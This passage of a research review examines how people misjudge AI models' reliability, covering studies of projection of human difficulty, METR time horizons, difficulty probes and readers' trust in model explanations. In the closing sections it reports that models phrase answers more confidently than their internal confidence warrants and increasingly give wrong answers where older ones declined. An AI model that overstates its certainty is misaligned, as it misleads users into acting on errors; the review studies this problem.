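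The score is also flawed because it is linear in b and therefore not proper. A person who thinks the model has an 80% chance of answering correctly does best by reporting 100% if the threshold is 50% and 0% if it is 90%. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.5 for every model, better than every entry in the last three rows. A user who relied on no model would score about 0.97 or more at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues repeated the analysis with a weighted log loss, where lower is better. GPT-4 was still the best model at 95%, with 0.917 against 0.929 for Alpaca, and came last only at 99%, with 0.977 against 0.938.

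The survey is still good evidence that people generalize from single answers in regular ways, but it provides very little support for preferring a weaker model when errors have serious consequences.

### Easy failures and hard successes

The survey participant who thought less of the language model for getting an easy question wrong was following a rule that works for people. Dreyfuss and Raux describe this rule with a model of how a person judges ability. They assume, as in the item response theory that Kelly and colleagues used, that success depends on a single level of ability and on the problem's difficulty. They also assume that success on a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one.

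In a made-up example, an able student solves 95% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be able or weak gives that student a 45% chance of solving a hard problem. Seeing the student's result on one problem changes that forecast as follows.

| The teacher sees | Chance that the student is able | Forecast for another hard problem |
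|---|---|---|
| Success on a hard problem | 78% | 59% |
| Success on an easy problem | 54% | 47% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 27% | 34% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 20% | 30% |

All of this is sound reasoning about students. Projection enters when the person applies it to an AI and takes human difficulty as the measure of difficulty:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

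At λ = 0 the person judges difficulty for the AI correctly, and at λ = 1 the person assumes that it finds hard exactly what people find hard. ChatGPT 3.5 failed about a fifth of the school mathematics problems at every level of human difficulty, so failing an easy one revealed no more about it than failing a hard one. (How far other models' errors follow human difficulty is a separate matter.)

Before seeing any result, participants' forecasts for ChatGPT fell half as steeply with difficulty as their forecasts for a person. This could be because they project human difficulty onto ChatGPT only half as much, or because they think highly of it, which flattens the slope since no forecast can exceed 100%. Participants forecast exactly 100% in 43% of cases for ChatGPT, compared with 14% for people. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants most optimistic about other people,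 forecasts for a person fell by 0.35 points for each point of difficulty, close to the 0.32 for ChatGPT. People may therefore project human difficulty onto an AI nearly as much as onto a person they think is good at mathematics.

The researchers asked each participant to forecast whether ChatGPT, or a human test-taker, would solve one very hard problem. They then revealed how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different problem, from either the easiest or the hardest tenth of the set, and asked for the forecast again. Seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised belief in it by about 13 points more than seeing it solve an easy one. Each extra point of difficulty added 0.16 points to the rise, and the easy and hard problems it had solved were 80 points apart. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered belief by about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one, with an effect of 0.08 points per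 point of difficulty and a gap of 68 points. For a human test-taker, the differences were about 16 points after a success and 11 after a failure.

The larger effect after successes may have another cause. Participants forecast only hard problems, so those who had seen ChatGPT solve a hard problem may simply have expected it to solve similar ones. After failures, similarity should have had the opposite effect, making forecasts lower after a hard failure than after an easy one. Participants instead gave lower forecasts after the easy failure, so this smaller effect is clearer evidence of projection.

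### Handing over everything or nothing

Someone who projects fully assumes that an AI that is better than people at either easy or hard problems has more ability, and so should be better at both. They therefore cannot conclude that it is better at hard problems and worse at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person ends up using the AI for everything or for nothing, even when using it for only one kind of task would be best. A person who has never tried the AI can also stay pessimistic about it indefinitely, because they get no contrary evidence without trying it.

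They tested a weaker version of this prediction in August 2024. Participants saw 60 mathematics problems, half labeled "blue", of which people solved 78%, and half "green", of which people solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each kind. For each problem, participants chose either a random person or the AI to answer it, then learned whether their choice had solved it. At the end they decided who should answer ten new problems of each kind. Some participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others saw it presented as a "black box", with instructions that made no reference to a human being. The researchers assumed that the black-box presentation would reduce projection.

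The best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems. In the Morgan group, 55% of participants did this and 34% gave the AI every problem. In the black-box group, the shares were 73% and 15%. Giving the AI every problem would yield an average of 13.2 correct answers out of 20, only 1.2 fewer than the best division of labour (14.4) and 3.1 more than people working alone (10.1).

These percentages come from the second of two samples, with 59 and 58 people. In the first, with 150 and 159 people, the black-box presentation also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it did not increase the share who chose best. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so for the second sample they labelled the blue problems as grade-school level and the green ones as high-school level. This is a plausible fix, but the black-box presentation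 increased the share who chose best only after the labels were added.

The black-box label also lowered participants' expectations of the AI, which could have led them to hand over less work. The difference in full adoption stayed at about 20 percentage points when the researchers controlled for initial expectations, so lower expectations are probably not the whole explanation. Even in the Morgan group, most people learned from the feedback to split the work sensibly, so full projection describes at most a minority of users once they have seen a few dozen results.

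### Mistakes that no person would make

Strange mistakes can also put people off a chatbot. Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. One useless answer explains where in the car to install the seat, and another recommends a brand of baby food. A person who misunderstood the question might give the first answer but would hardly give the second. Dreyfuss and Raux expected people to treat the stranger mistake as a sign of a worse chatbot.

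They tested this with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing on ParentData.org. From real conversations, they selected pairs of failures in which users had asked the same question in different words. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair equally useless but had rated one a much more reasonable misunderstanding. They showed the reasonable failures to 451 current or expecting parents and the unreasonable ones to another 454.

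Unreasonable failures reduced belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and trust in it by 75% more. At the end, participants could take a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. The chatbot link was chosen by 49% of those who had seen reasonable failures and 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Afterwards, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second actually used the chatbot, but that is only about 15 people and 6 people.

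Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so their different beliefs cannot both have been accurate. Dreyfuss and Raux think the parents who saw strange mistakes were misled, because parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful. The experiment provides stronger evidence that parents reacted to strange mistakes than that they were wrong to do so. Strange mistakes may not predict how often a chatbot fails, but a parent could still infer from them that its failures will be odd.

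### Projecting one's own choices

The participants in the mathematics study expected the model to struggle with problems that people generally find hard. He, Shorrer and Xia found in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* that people also project their individual preferences onto a model. In January 2025 they asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user.

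Participants' predictions about GPT-4o tracked their own choices. For each extra token that participants gave to the stranger, they predicted that GPT-4o would give 0.35 tokens more. The corresponding figures for the other problems ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Participants who had been generous in similar problems also predicted a larger gift from GPT-4o when it had 200 tokens, a choice they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating earlier answers.

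A second group of 300 predicted other people's choices and projected their own choices onto them about as strongly. Their predictions were more accurate because other people's choices were in fact similar to their own. Experience with AI tools did not seem to help people predict GPT-4o's choices. Frequent users projected about as much as others and were no more accurate. These participants never saw GPT-4o's choices, so the experiment measures their prior expectations, not what they would learn from watching it.

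### When a better model leaves its users worse off

An improved AI model can hurt people who underestimate how far it departs from what they want. He, Shorrer and Xia show this mathematically, taking the loss from a decision to be its squared distance from the best choice. Suppose that a user's default choice has an expected loss of 1, that the effort of studying the problem would outweigh that loss, and that the user notices only half of the AI's bias. If the bias is 2.1, the user sees 1.05, expects a loss of 1.10 from delegating, and keeps the default. If an improved AI has a bias of 1.9, the user sees 0.95, expects a loss of 0.90, and delegates, but the actual loss is 3.61.

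*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) derives a similar result for work that a person and an AI share. A worker sets up a project, the AI attempts it, and the worker then spends t hours checking and correcting it. The project succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−a−t), where a is the AI's capability at this kind of work. A larger t makes success more likely but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker picks the t that would yield the most successes if the AI were as capable as the worker believes.

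Take a worker with 100 hours, a setup time of one hour per project, and an AI that would succeed alone on 21% of projects. The results under their formula are:

| Worker's belief about the AI's success alone | Checking time per project | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 1.15 hours | 31.8 |
| 7% (too low) | 1.03 hours | 35.3 |
| 21% (correct) | 0.80 hours | 35.7 |
| 50% (too high) | None | 20.6 |

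In this example, a worker who underestimates the AI's capability by a factor of three loses less than half a project. A worker who overestimates it by the same factor does much worse than they could with no AI, because they rush through 100 projects without checking any. A more capable AI can therefore reduce the number of successes. If the AI succeeded alone on only 10% of projects and the worker overestimated it by the same factor, they would still spend 0.69 hours checking each project and would have 32.3 successes. Replacing that AI with the one that succeeds alone on 21% lowers the total to 20.6.

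Qi and Wang prove that such a decline occurs whenever the overestimate is large enough, and that underestimates only slow the gains from a better AI. The overestimate does harm only in a middle range of capability. In this example, once the AI succeeds alone on half the projects, skipping the checks is the right policy and the overestimate no longer matters.

Their paper contains no experiment, and its result depends on the worker's overestimate persisting as the AI improves. But the choices of the participants who gave Morgan only the hard problems suggest that people can correct some of their misjudgements when they see the result of every choice. The formula also treats all projects as alike, whereas real workers can spend their checking time on the projects where they expect the AI to fail.

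## Do models fail on what people find hard?

People expect a model to fail on tasks that look hard to them, and they choose which answers to check accordingly. This projection is a sound rule if models struggle with what people find hard, but otherwise it leads people to check the wrong answers. The evidence mostly supports a weaker version of the rule, in which models fail more often on hard items but still fail on some easy ones.

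### Five kinds of task, from easy to nearly impossible

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) report the broadest test in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. It covered 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the open research project BigScience. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text. The others were also trained to follow instructions or to give answers that people rate highly. Every model answered items from five domains.

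| Domain | Items | Measure of human difficulty | Example and its difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Sums of numbers with 1 to 100 digits | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120: 35 |
| Anagrams | Scrambled words of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | "efe": 18 |
| Locality | Largest city within some distance of a place | Obscurity of the city | Within 27 km of Toronto: 92 |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's own difficulty ratings | Speed of light in moving glass: 72 |
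| Transforms | Reformatting or editing information | Amount of text and of editing | Find the domain in an email address: 39 |

The scores come from a survey of people recruited through Prolific. The researchers used the survey to find the measures that best matched people's expectations and to convert them to a common scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of average people expected to fail. They then gave each model every item in 15 phrasings, collected about 4.2 million answers, and sorted each domain's items by difficulty into 30 equal groups.

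Every model's accuracy fell as difficulty rose, and the correlation was high in every case except BLOOM on addition. But almost no model was fully reliable, even on the easiest items. The GPT models made mistakes on simple anagrams, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. It was nearly perfect only on easy science questions.

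Some of these items are easy only compared with the others. The three locality examples in the paper all score above 91, which means people would expect nearly everyone to fail them, so a model that misses one is not failing a question that users thought was easy. The anagrams are better evidence, since few people would expect trouble with "efe". Phrasing probably accounts for some of the failures. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who gets a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" and a right one to "3913 + 92 =". Their success rates average over such differences in wording.

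### A strong correlation without a safe zone

Accuracy can fall steadily with difficulty without there being any level below which a user can rely on the model's answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a separate measure, difficulty concordance, which is high when one level of difficulty cleanly separates successes from failures. It is perfect when a model passes everything up to that level and fails everything beyond it. If success falls along a smooth S-shaped curve, the score is 100x/(x + 1), where x is the curve's steepest slope, so a slope of 1 scores 50 and a slope of 3 scores 75.

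The table uses three invented models to show how concordance and correlation can differ. Each model answers 500 items, 100 at each of five levels of human difficulty. The last two columns give Brier scores for a forecaster who knows only the model's base rate and for one who also knows its success rate at each level.

| Invented model | Success rate, easiest to hardest | Rank correlation across levels | AUC of difficulty | Brier, base rate | Brier, with difficulty |
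|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloping | 80, 65, 50, 35, 20% | −1 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.205 |
| Stepped | 100, 100, 50, 0, 0% | −0.95 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Improved | 80, 75, 70, 65, 60% | −1 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.205 |

The sloping model has a perfect rank correlation with difficulty, yet it fails a fifth of the easiest items. A user who can accept errors on 5% of items cannot use it on any of the five levels. The stepped model has a slightly weaker correlation, because of ties, but the same user can use it on the two easiest levels, or 200 items, with no errors. Projection puts the levels in the right order for both models, but a user who assumes that easy items are safe will be wrong about the sloping model.

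The improved model does at least as well as the sloping one at every level, but its failures are harder to foresee, because knowing an item's difficulty lowers the Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.205. Zhou and colleagues found the same combination in real models. Those trained to follow instructions were more often correct than the raw ones but less concordant with human difficulty. Part of what the paper's title calls lower reliability is therefore a side effect of getting more hard items right without perfecting the easy ones. (The title also reflects two other findings: newer models give wrong answers where older ones gave none, and people often fail to notice the errors.)

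### Why school mathematics gave a different result

In the first version of their paper, Dreyfuss and Raux reported that ChatGPT's performance on 414 school mathematics problems was uncorrelated with how difficult people found them. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5 but found that its accuracy fell as difficulty increased, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement.

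The mathematics result is also less precise than "uncorrelated" suggests. The fitted slope was −0.001, with a standard error of 0.001. For 414 problems, a standard error of that size makes sense only if the slope is the change in the chance of success per percentage point of human difficulty. The estimate then implies that success falls by 8 points across 80 points of difficulty, with a range of two standard errors either way running from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 8. Participants' forecasts for ChatGPT fell by about 26 points over the same range. That decline was probably too steep, but the data can't rule out a real and fairly substantial slope, because ChatGPT failed only about 75 of the problems, too few to estimate the slope precisely.

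The two studies also analysed their results at different levels. Zhou and colleagues correlated difficulty with success rates averaged over groups of items and over phrasings, which removes most of the noise, while Dreyfuss and Raux related difficulty to success on individual problems. The invented improved model has a correlation of −1 across its five levels but only −0.15 across its 500 items, so two researchers could describe the same model in nearly opposite terms.

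Whether models fail on what people find hard probably also depends on what makes the items hard. Extra carries in a sum or extra letters in an anagram add steps for both people and models, and the items included sums of up to 100 digits, which few people would attempt. Dreyfuss and Raux's difficulty scores came from adults, who miss school problems for reasons that may not affect a language model, such as forgetting a formula or misreading the question. The share of people who failed each problem varied widely, but all the problems were school mathematics.

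ChatGPT's high accuracy of 82% is a weaker explanation for its flat curve, because its failures were spread over easy and hard problems. High accuracy does flatten the curve, but if ChatGPT struggled with the same problems as people, its few failures would still fall mostly on the hard ones.

### Human working time as a predictor

The difficulty of programming and research tasks can be measured by how long a competent person needs to complete them, which doesn't depend on opinions or on a fixed group of test-takers. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used this measure to build a predictor of model success. They work mostly at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

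Their 170 tasks range from single steps that take a person one second to projects that take 30 hours. Recognizing a shell script among four file names takes three seconds, for example, and speeding up a trading program with specialized graphics-chip code takes eight hours. Experienced professionals spent 2,529 hours on timed attempts, and the researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no timings. Each model then attempted each task about eight times. For a task that takes a person time t, the fitted formula is:

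chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. The task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time was roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon. For o3, that would be 22 minutes, which would make β about 0.86. The formula then gives o3 a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task and a 22% chance on an eight-hour one.

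The logarithm of human time explains 80% to 83% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate. The figure is this high partly because averaging removes the peculiarities of individual models, and partly because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, which makes any relationship with length look strong. Human time is much less informative among tasks of similar length. Kwa and colleagues note that such tasks "vary widely in difficulty for models", so human time is little help in choosing which of several one-hour tasks to give a model.

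The kind of work explains part of the remaining variation. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. (ADeLe, a method that rates items on many separate demands, is a more general attempt to go beyond a single scale.) Domain matters even more. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, so a model with a four-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of roughly two to six minutes on those tasks. The note also cites OpenAI's finding that the price of a freelance programming job, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with a model's success at it.

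It also matters whose time researchers measure. On a small set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models performed as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A maintainer who judges an issue's difficulty by how long they would take to fix it would therefore expect too much of a model. The models' main disadvantage is presumably that, like the contractors, they don't know the code.

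Some of the scatter is measurement error. In March, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. More accurate timings would presumably make human time a better predictor.

In the same analysis, METR compared ways of fitting the curve by how well they predicted results on groups of related tasks left out of the fit. Using the same slope, β, for all models predicted best. These tasks therefore give no good evidence that success falls less sharply with human difficulty for some models than for others, although Zhou and colleagues found such a difference for models trained to follow instructions. METR's tasks may be too few to reveal one.

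The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that variation among tasks of equal length makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. Suppose a typical task of some length has an 80% chance of success, but half the tasks of that length have a 35% chance and the other half 97%. These are equally far from 80% on the log-odds scale that the formula uses, yet they average only 66%. Such variation does lower the average, but METR fits its curve to the pooled results of tasks at each length, so the curve should already reflect much of this effect. METR's alternative fits for recent models also mostly lengthened the 80% horizon, in some cases doubling it, so a tenfold error seems doubtful.

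The method is running out of tasks long enough to test the strongest current models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated chart, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing task set.

### Working backwards from failures to human time

If models fail on tasks that take people a long time, their failures should indicate how long a task takes people. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested this using item response theory, the method that Kelly and colleagues applied to trivia scores. They estimated each task's difficulty only from which models passed it and which failed, then compared the estimates with human times for METR's tasks. The estimates explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

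That figure rests on the same tasks and timings as the one from Kwa and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm theirs. The more informative test applied the same conversion to tasks whose human times came from other sources. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues that annotators had sorted into four ranges of working time. Predicted times for these issues rose from each range to the next and matched the annotations better than direct estimates by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of late 2025.

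On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, the predictions explained only 45% of the variation in human times, although 92.3% of them were within a factor of two. That percentage could come from as few as 13 tasks. Liu and colleagues left out challenges that no model had solved, because they could not reliably estimate how hard those were. The 45% figure is probably closer to what a user can expect when comparing tasks within one field.

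BRIDGE pools the results of many models, so it measures what is hard for models in general. Its order of difficulty can closely match how long tasks take people, even when a given model fails tasks that most others pass. A person who knows only how hard a task is for people can't foresee those individual failures.

### What a model's activations reveal about difficulty

Several groups have tested whether a problem's difficulty can be predicted from a model's activations before the model starts to answer. They train a probe, a simple formula that predicts a label, such as how hard students found the problem, from the activations. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) did this with 60 models. For problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty, and for programming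 contest problems the figure was 0.81. The best probe reached only 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, but there the difficulty labels came from other language models' results.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for language models. Their comparison changes both the labels and the problems, so it can't separate the two. (*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that probes can read annotated difficulty for olympiad-style problems, without making this comparison.)

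Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, removed that problem by using the same AMC items for both labels. One probe predicted how difficult each item was for people, and the other predicted how often the model solved it. GPT-OSS-20B, a model OpenAI released in 2025, can reason at low, medium or high effort before answering.

| Model | Rank correlation, human difficulty | Rank correlation, own success rate |
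|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Human difficulty was easier to read than the model's own success in every case. This doesn't require much understanding by the model, because a formula using only the words of the problem already reached 0.72 to 0.74. The fall from 0.58 to 0.40 is partly due to measurement, since GPT-OSS had only five attempts per problem and better models tie at five out of five on more problems. This can't explain the whole gap between human difficulty and model success, because the Qwen models had 50 attempts per problem and their success was still harder to read.

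The probe for the model's own success nevertheless predicted its failures better than human difficulty did at every level of effort. The correlation between that probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort, as the model reasoned longer and solved more of the problems students find hard. A model's expected failures on competition mathematics therefore still follow human difficulty to some extent, so mathematics as a subject can't explain why Dreyfuss and Raux found almost no relationship.

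A user can also see how long a model reasons. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS wrote more on problems that people find harder, even problems it could solve reliably. Longer answers were also correct less often, which makes it hard to defend their view that length is a sign of human difficulty and not of likely failure.

### Do newer models still fail on easy tasks?

In its March analysis, METR reports that language models still occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. This includes Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon of any model, at about 12 hours.

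A few such failures have a large effect on the fitted curve because the fit uses log loss. One failure on a task where a steep curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success adds as much loss as ten failures on tasks with even odds, so the fitted curve ends up shallower. To measure this effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record had more successes, because a steeper curve also drops faster on long tasks.

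The analysis does not report how often Opus 4.6 failed the short tasks. People also make mistakes on trivial tasks, and METR estimates from research on human reliability that they do so between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 times. When METR capped every model's chance of success at 99.5% to allow for such mistakes, the curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as before. The cap was a rough choice, not an estimate of the models' failure rate. A 15-minute programming task is much harder than unscrambling "efe", so these failures are not directly comparable with those that Zhou and colleagues found.

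To show that a model is safe on easy tasks, researchers would need to test it on far more of them. METR estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. Even if a model passed all 300, its true failure rate could still be around 1%. The share of tasks with faults of their own, such as an incorrect answer key, would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a model that never made a mistake would score 98% and appear to have no safe zone.

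## Can people tell right answers from wrong ones after reading them?

Models sometimes fail even at easy tasks, so users who want to catch mistakes have to read the answers. In principle, reading can only help, because the reader has everything a forecaster had, plus the answer. Checking an answer can also take much less effort than finding one. For example, to confirm that "fee" unscrambles "efe", a person only has to compare the letters.

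Some answers are harder to check. Zhou and colleagues also asked for the largest city within 98 km of Altea, and a reader who doesn't know the area can't tell from a city's name whether it is right. That reader can only go by how the answer is written, and a language model can write as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. If the reader takes fluency as a sign of knowledge, seeing the answer may not help and could even make their judgement worse.

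### What readers learn from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people judge answers from the text alone. In their first experiment, 122 native English speakers in the United States each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Two groups saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, answered by GPT-3.5 or by Google's PaLM 2. A third group saw short trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. (The paper calls this model GPT-4o, but its methods section names the smaller version.)

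The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers. Readers never saw those numbers. For each model, the researchers chose about 350 questions on which its confidence ranged from low to high.

| | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, wording matched to confidence |
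|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.689 |
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

The last column comes from a second experiment. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy. The researchers grouped similar probability estimates, compared each group's average estimate with the share of answers that were right, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.264 means an average gap of about 26 percentage points.

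Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the discrimination gap for AUC and the calibration gap for calibration error. The discrimination gap was large for all three models, and readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The calibration gap was small for trivia but large for the multiple-choice questions, mostly because readers were too confident. UC Irvine (2025), the lead author's university, summarized the research as showing that people "generally overestimate" the accuracy of language models.

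How much people overestimate a model depends partly on the choice of questions. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment, because the researchers had included many on which it was unsure. A reader who gave every answer an 85% chance of being correct would have been right on average for the larger sample but 22 points too high in the experiment. Choosing questions this way can't explain the results for multiple-choice questions, where GPT-3.5's accuracy was only 8 points lower on the selected questions than on the full test, and PaLM 2's was 1 point lower. The selection also didn't give the models an unfair advantage in telling right answers from wrong ones, since their AUCs on the full sets were similar or higher (0.78, 0.73 and 0.85).

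### How much of the gap is ignorance of the subject?

The comparison between readers and models is also uneven because a model's internal confidence draws on whatever it learned about the subject in training, while the readers had only their own knowledge and one short text. For the multiple-choice questions, that text was also poor evidence. The researchers first recorded the model's answer, then gave it back to the model and asked why it had chosen that answer. This kind of prompt encourages the model to defend its answer, whether or not it is right. If the model had worked through the question before answering, its mistakes might have been easier to see.

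Most readers also couldn't have answered the questions themselves. Steyvers and colleagues cite an accuracy of 35% for online workers on similar questions, where guessing gives 25%. A simple calculation shows what such limited knowledge would be worth. Suppose a reader knows the answers to a share k of the questions, judges those perfectly, and gives the same middling estimate for all the others. If k is the same for questions the model got right and those it got wrong, the reader's AUC is

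AUC = 1 − (1 − k)²/2

Someone who knows 13% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 35% on a four-option test. Putting 13% into the formula gives an AUC of 0.62, slightly above the 0.589 and 0.602 that readers of the multiple-choice explanations reached. These readers therefore did about as well as people would if they learned nothing from the explanations and relied on what they already knew. The 0.62 estimate is rough and probably a little high, because the model is likely to get the questions people know right too.

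The readers' own answers also suggest that they knew little that the model didn't. After judging the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, readers chose their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two answers differed, the reader was right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Overall, readers answered 51% of questions correctly in the experiment with GPT-3.5, which answered 52% correctly, and 45% in the experiment with PaLM 2, which answered 47% correctly.

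Readers who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% were hardly better than other readers at judging GPT-3.5's answers (AUC 0.600 versus 0.579). But people who feel they know a topic may not know the answer to a particular question, so this result doesn't show that real expertise is useless for checking answers.

### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues tested which features of an explanation affect readers' confidence. Another 179 people judged answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while answers without an explanation had about nine. Each question appeared about equally often in all nine versions, so the stated certainty was unrelated to the model's real confidence.

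Readers believed an answer more when its wording was more certain or its explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the researchers found moderate evidence of no real difference. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, presumably because the arbitrary statements of certainty misled people.

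The instruction to sound unsure sometimes changed the content of the explanation as well as its tone. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and the correct answer is that they then have the same velocity. GPT-3.5 had chosen that option, but when the prompt asked for a very short explanation of why it was unsure, the explanation ended by naming a different option as correct. Readers who trusted such a reply less were responding to the contradiction between the answer and the explanation as well as to the expression of doubt.

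Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They set two confidence thresholds for each model and kept only the judgements in which the wording fitted. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" fitted any answer with an internal confidence of 65% or less, and "sure" fitted any above 75%. Matched wording narrowed the discrimination gap by between a third and two thirds, depending on the model (last column of the table). It also reduced calibration error for all three models, and readers' confidence in the trivia answers was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini's own.

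These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, averaging over all the thresholds they tried gave an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, compared with 0.589 and 0.264 for the default explanations, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on the choice of thresholds. In another experiment, 81 people read default explanations that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had rewritten to sound more or less certain, and matched wording brought similar gains.

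Readers could have improved without getting better at checking answers. They could ignore the explanation and follow the words "sure" and "not sure", which now gave some indication of the model's internal confidence. This helps readers decide which answers to doubt, but not find the right ones. When the wording matched the model's confidence, readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate than before.

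Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound more certain than their internal confidence warrants. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model that has already committed to an answer may also tend to produce text that fits it. The researchers didn't test either explanation in their experiments, and the second effect may come partly from their prompts, in which they gave the model the answer before asking for reasons.

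### Which wrong answers do people accept?

The readers in these experiments had to judge specialist questions and obscure trivia. Zhou and colleagues asked people to check models' answers to sums, anagrams and other tasks, and to label each output correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant output, such as a refusal, an evasion or text unrelated to the question, gives no real answer. The researchers were most concerned with wrong answers that people marked as correct, because a user would act on these without knowing they were wrong.

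According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*, participants typically mistook wrong answers for right ones 10% to 40% of the time. The rate may vary partly because some answers are harder to check than others. A person can redo a short sum or compare the letters of an anagram, but has to look up the largest city in an unfamiliar region.

Zhou and colleagues report that people frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. They also looked for a range of easy questions where users would be safe, either because the models made no errors or because people could catch them. They conclude that making models larger and training them to follow instructions had not produced such a range. This is worse for users than if the models merely made errors on easy questions, because occasional errors on easy sums would do little harm if people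 reliably noticed them.

The shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly makes the problem worse. Readers can easily tell when a model has avoided a question, so many of the older models' failures were obvious. Suppose an older model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and avoids 30, while a newer one answers 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. If readers accept a quarter of the wrong answers from each, unnoticed errors rise from 5 to 10, even though the newer model is right more often. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern when they compared raw models with those trained to follow instructions.

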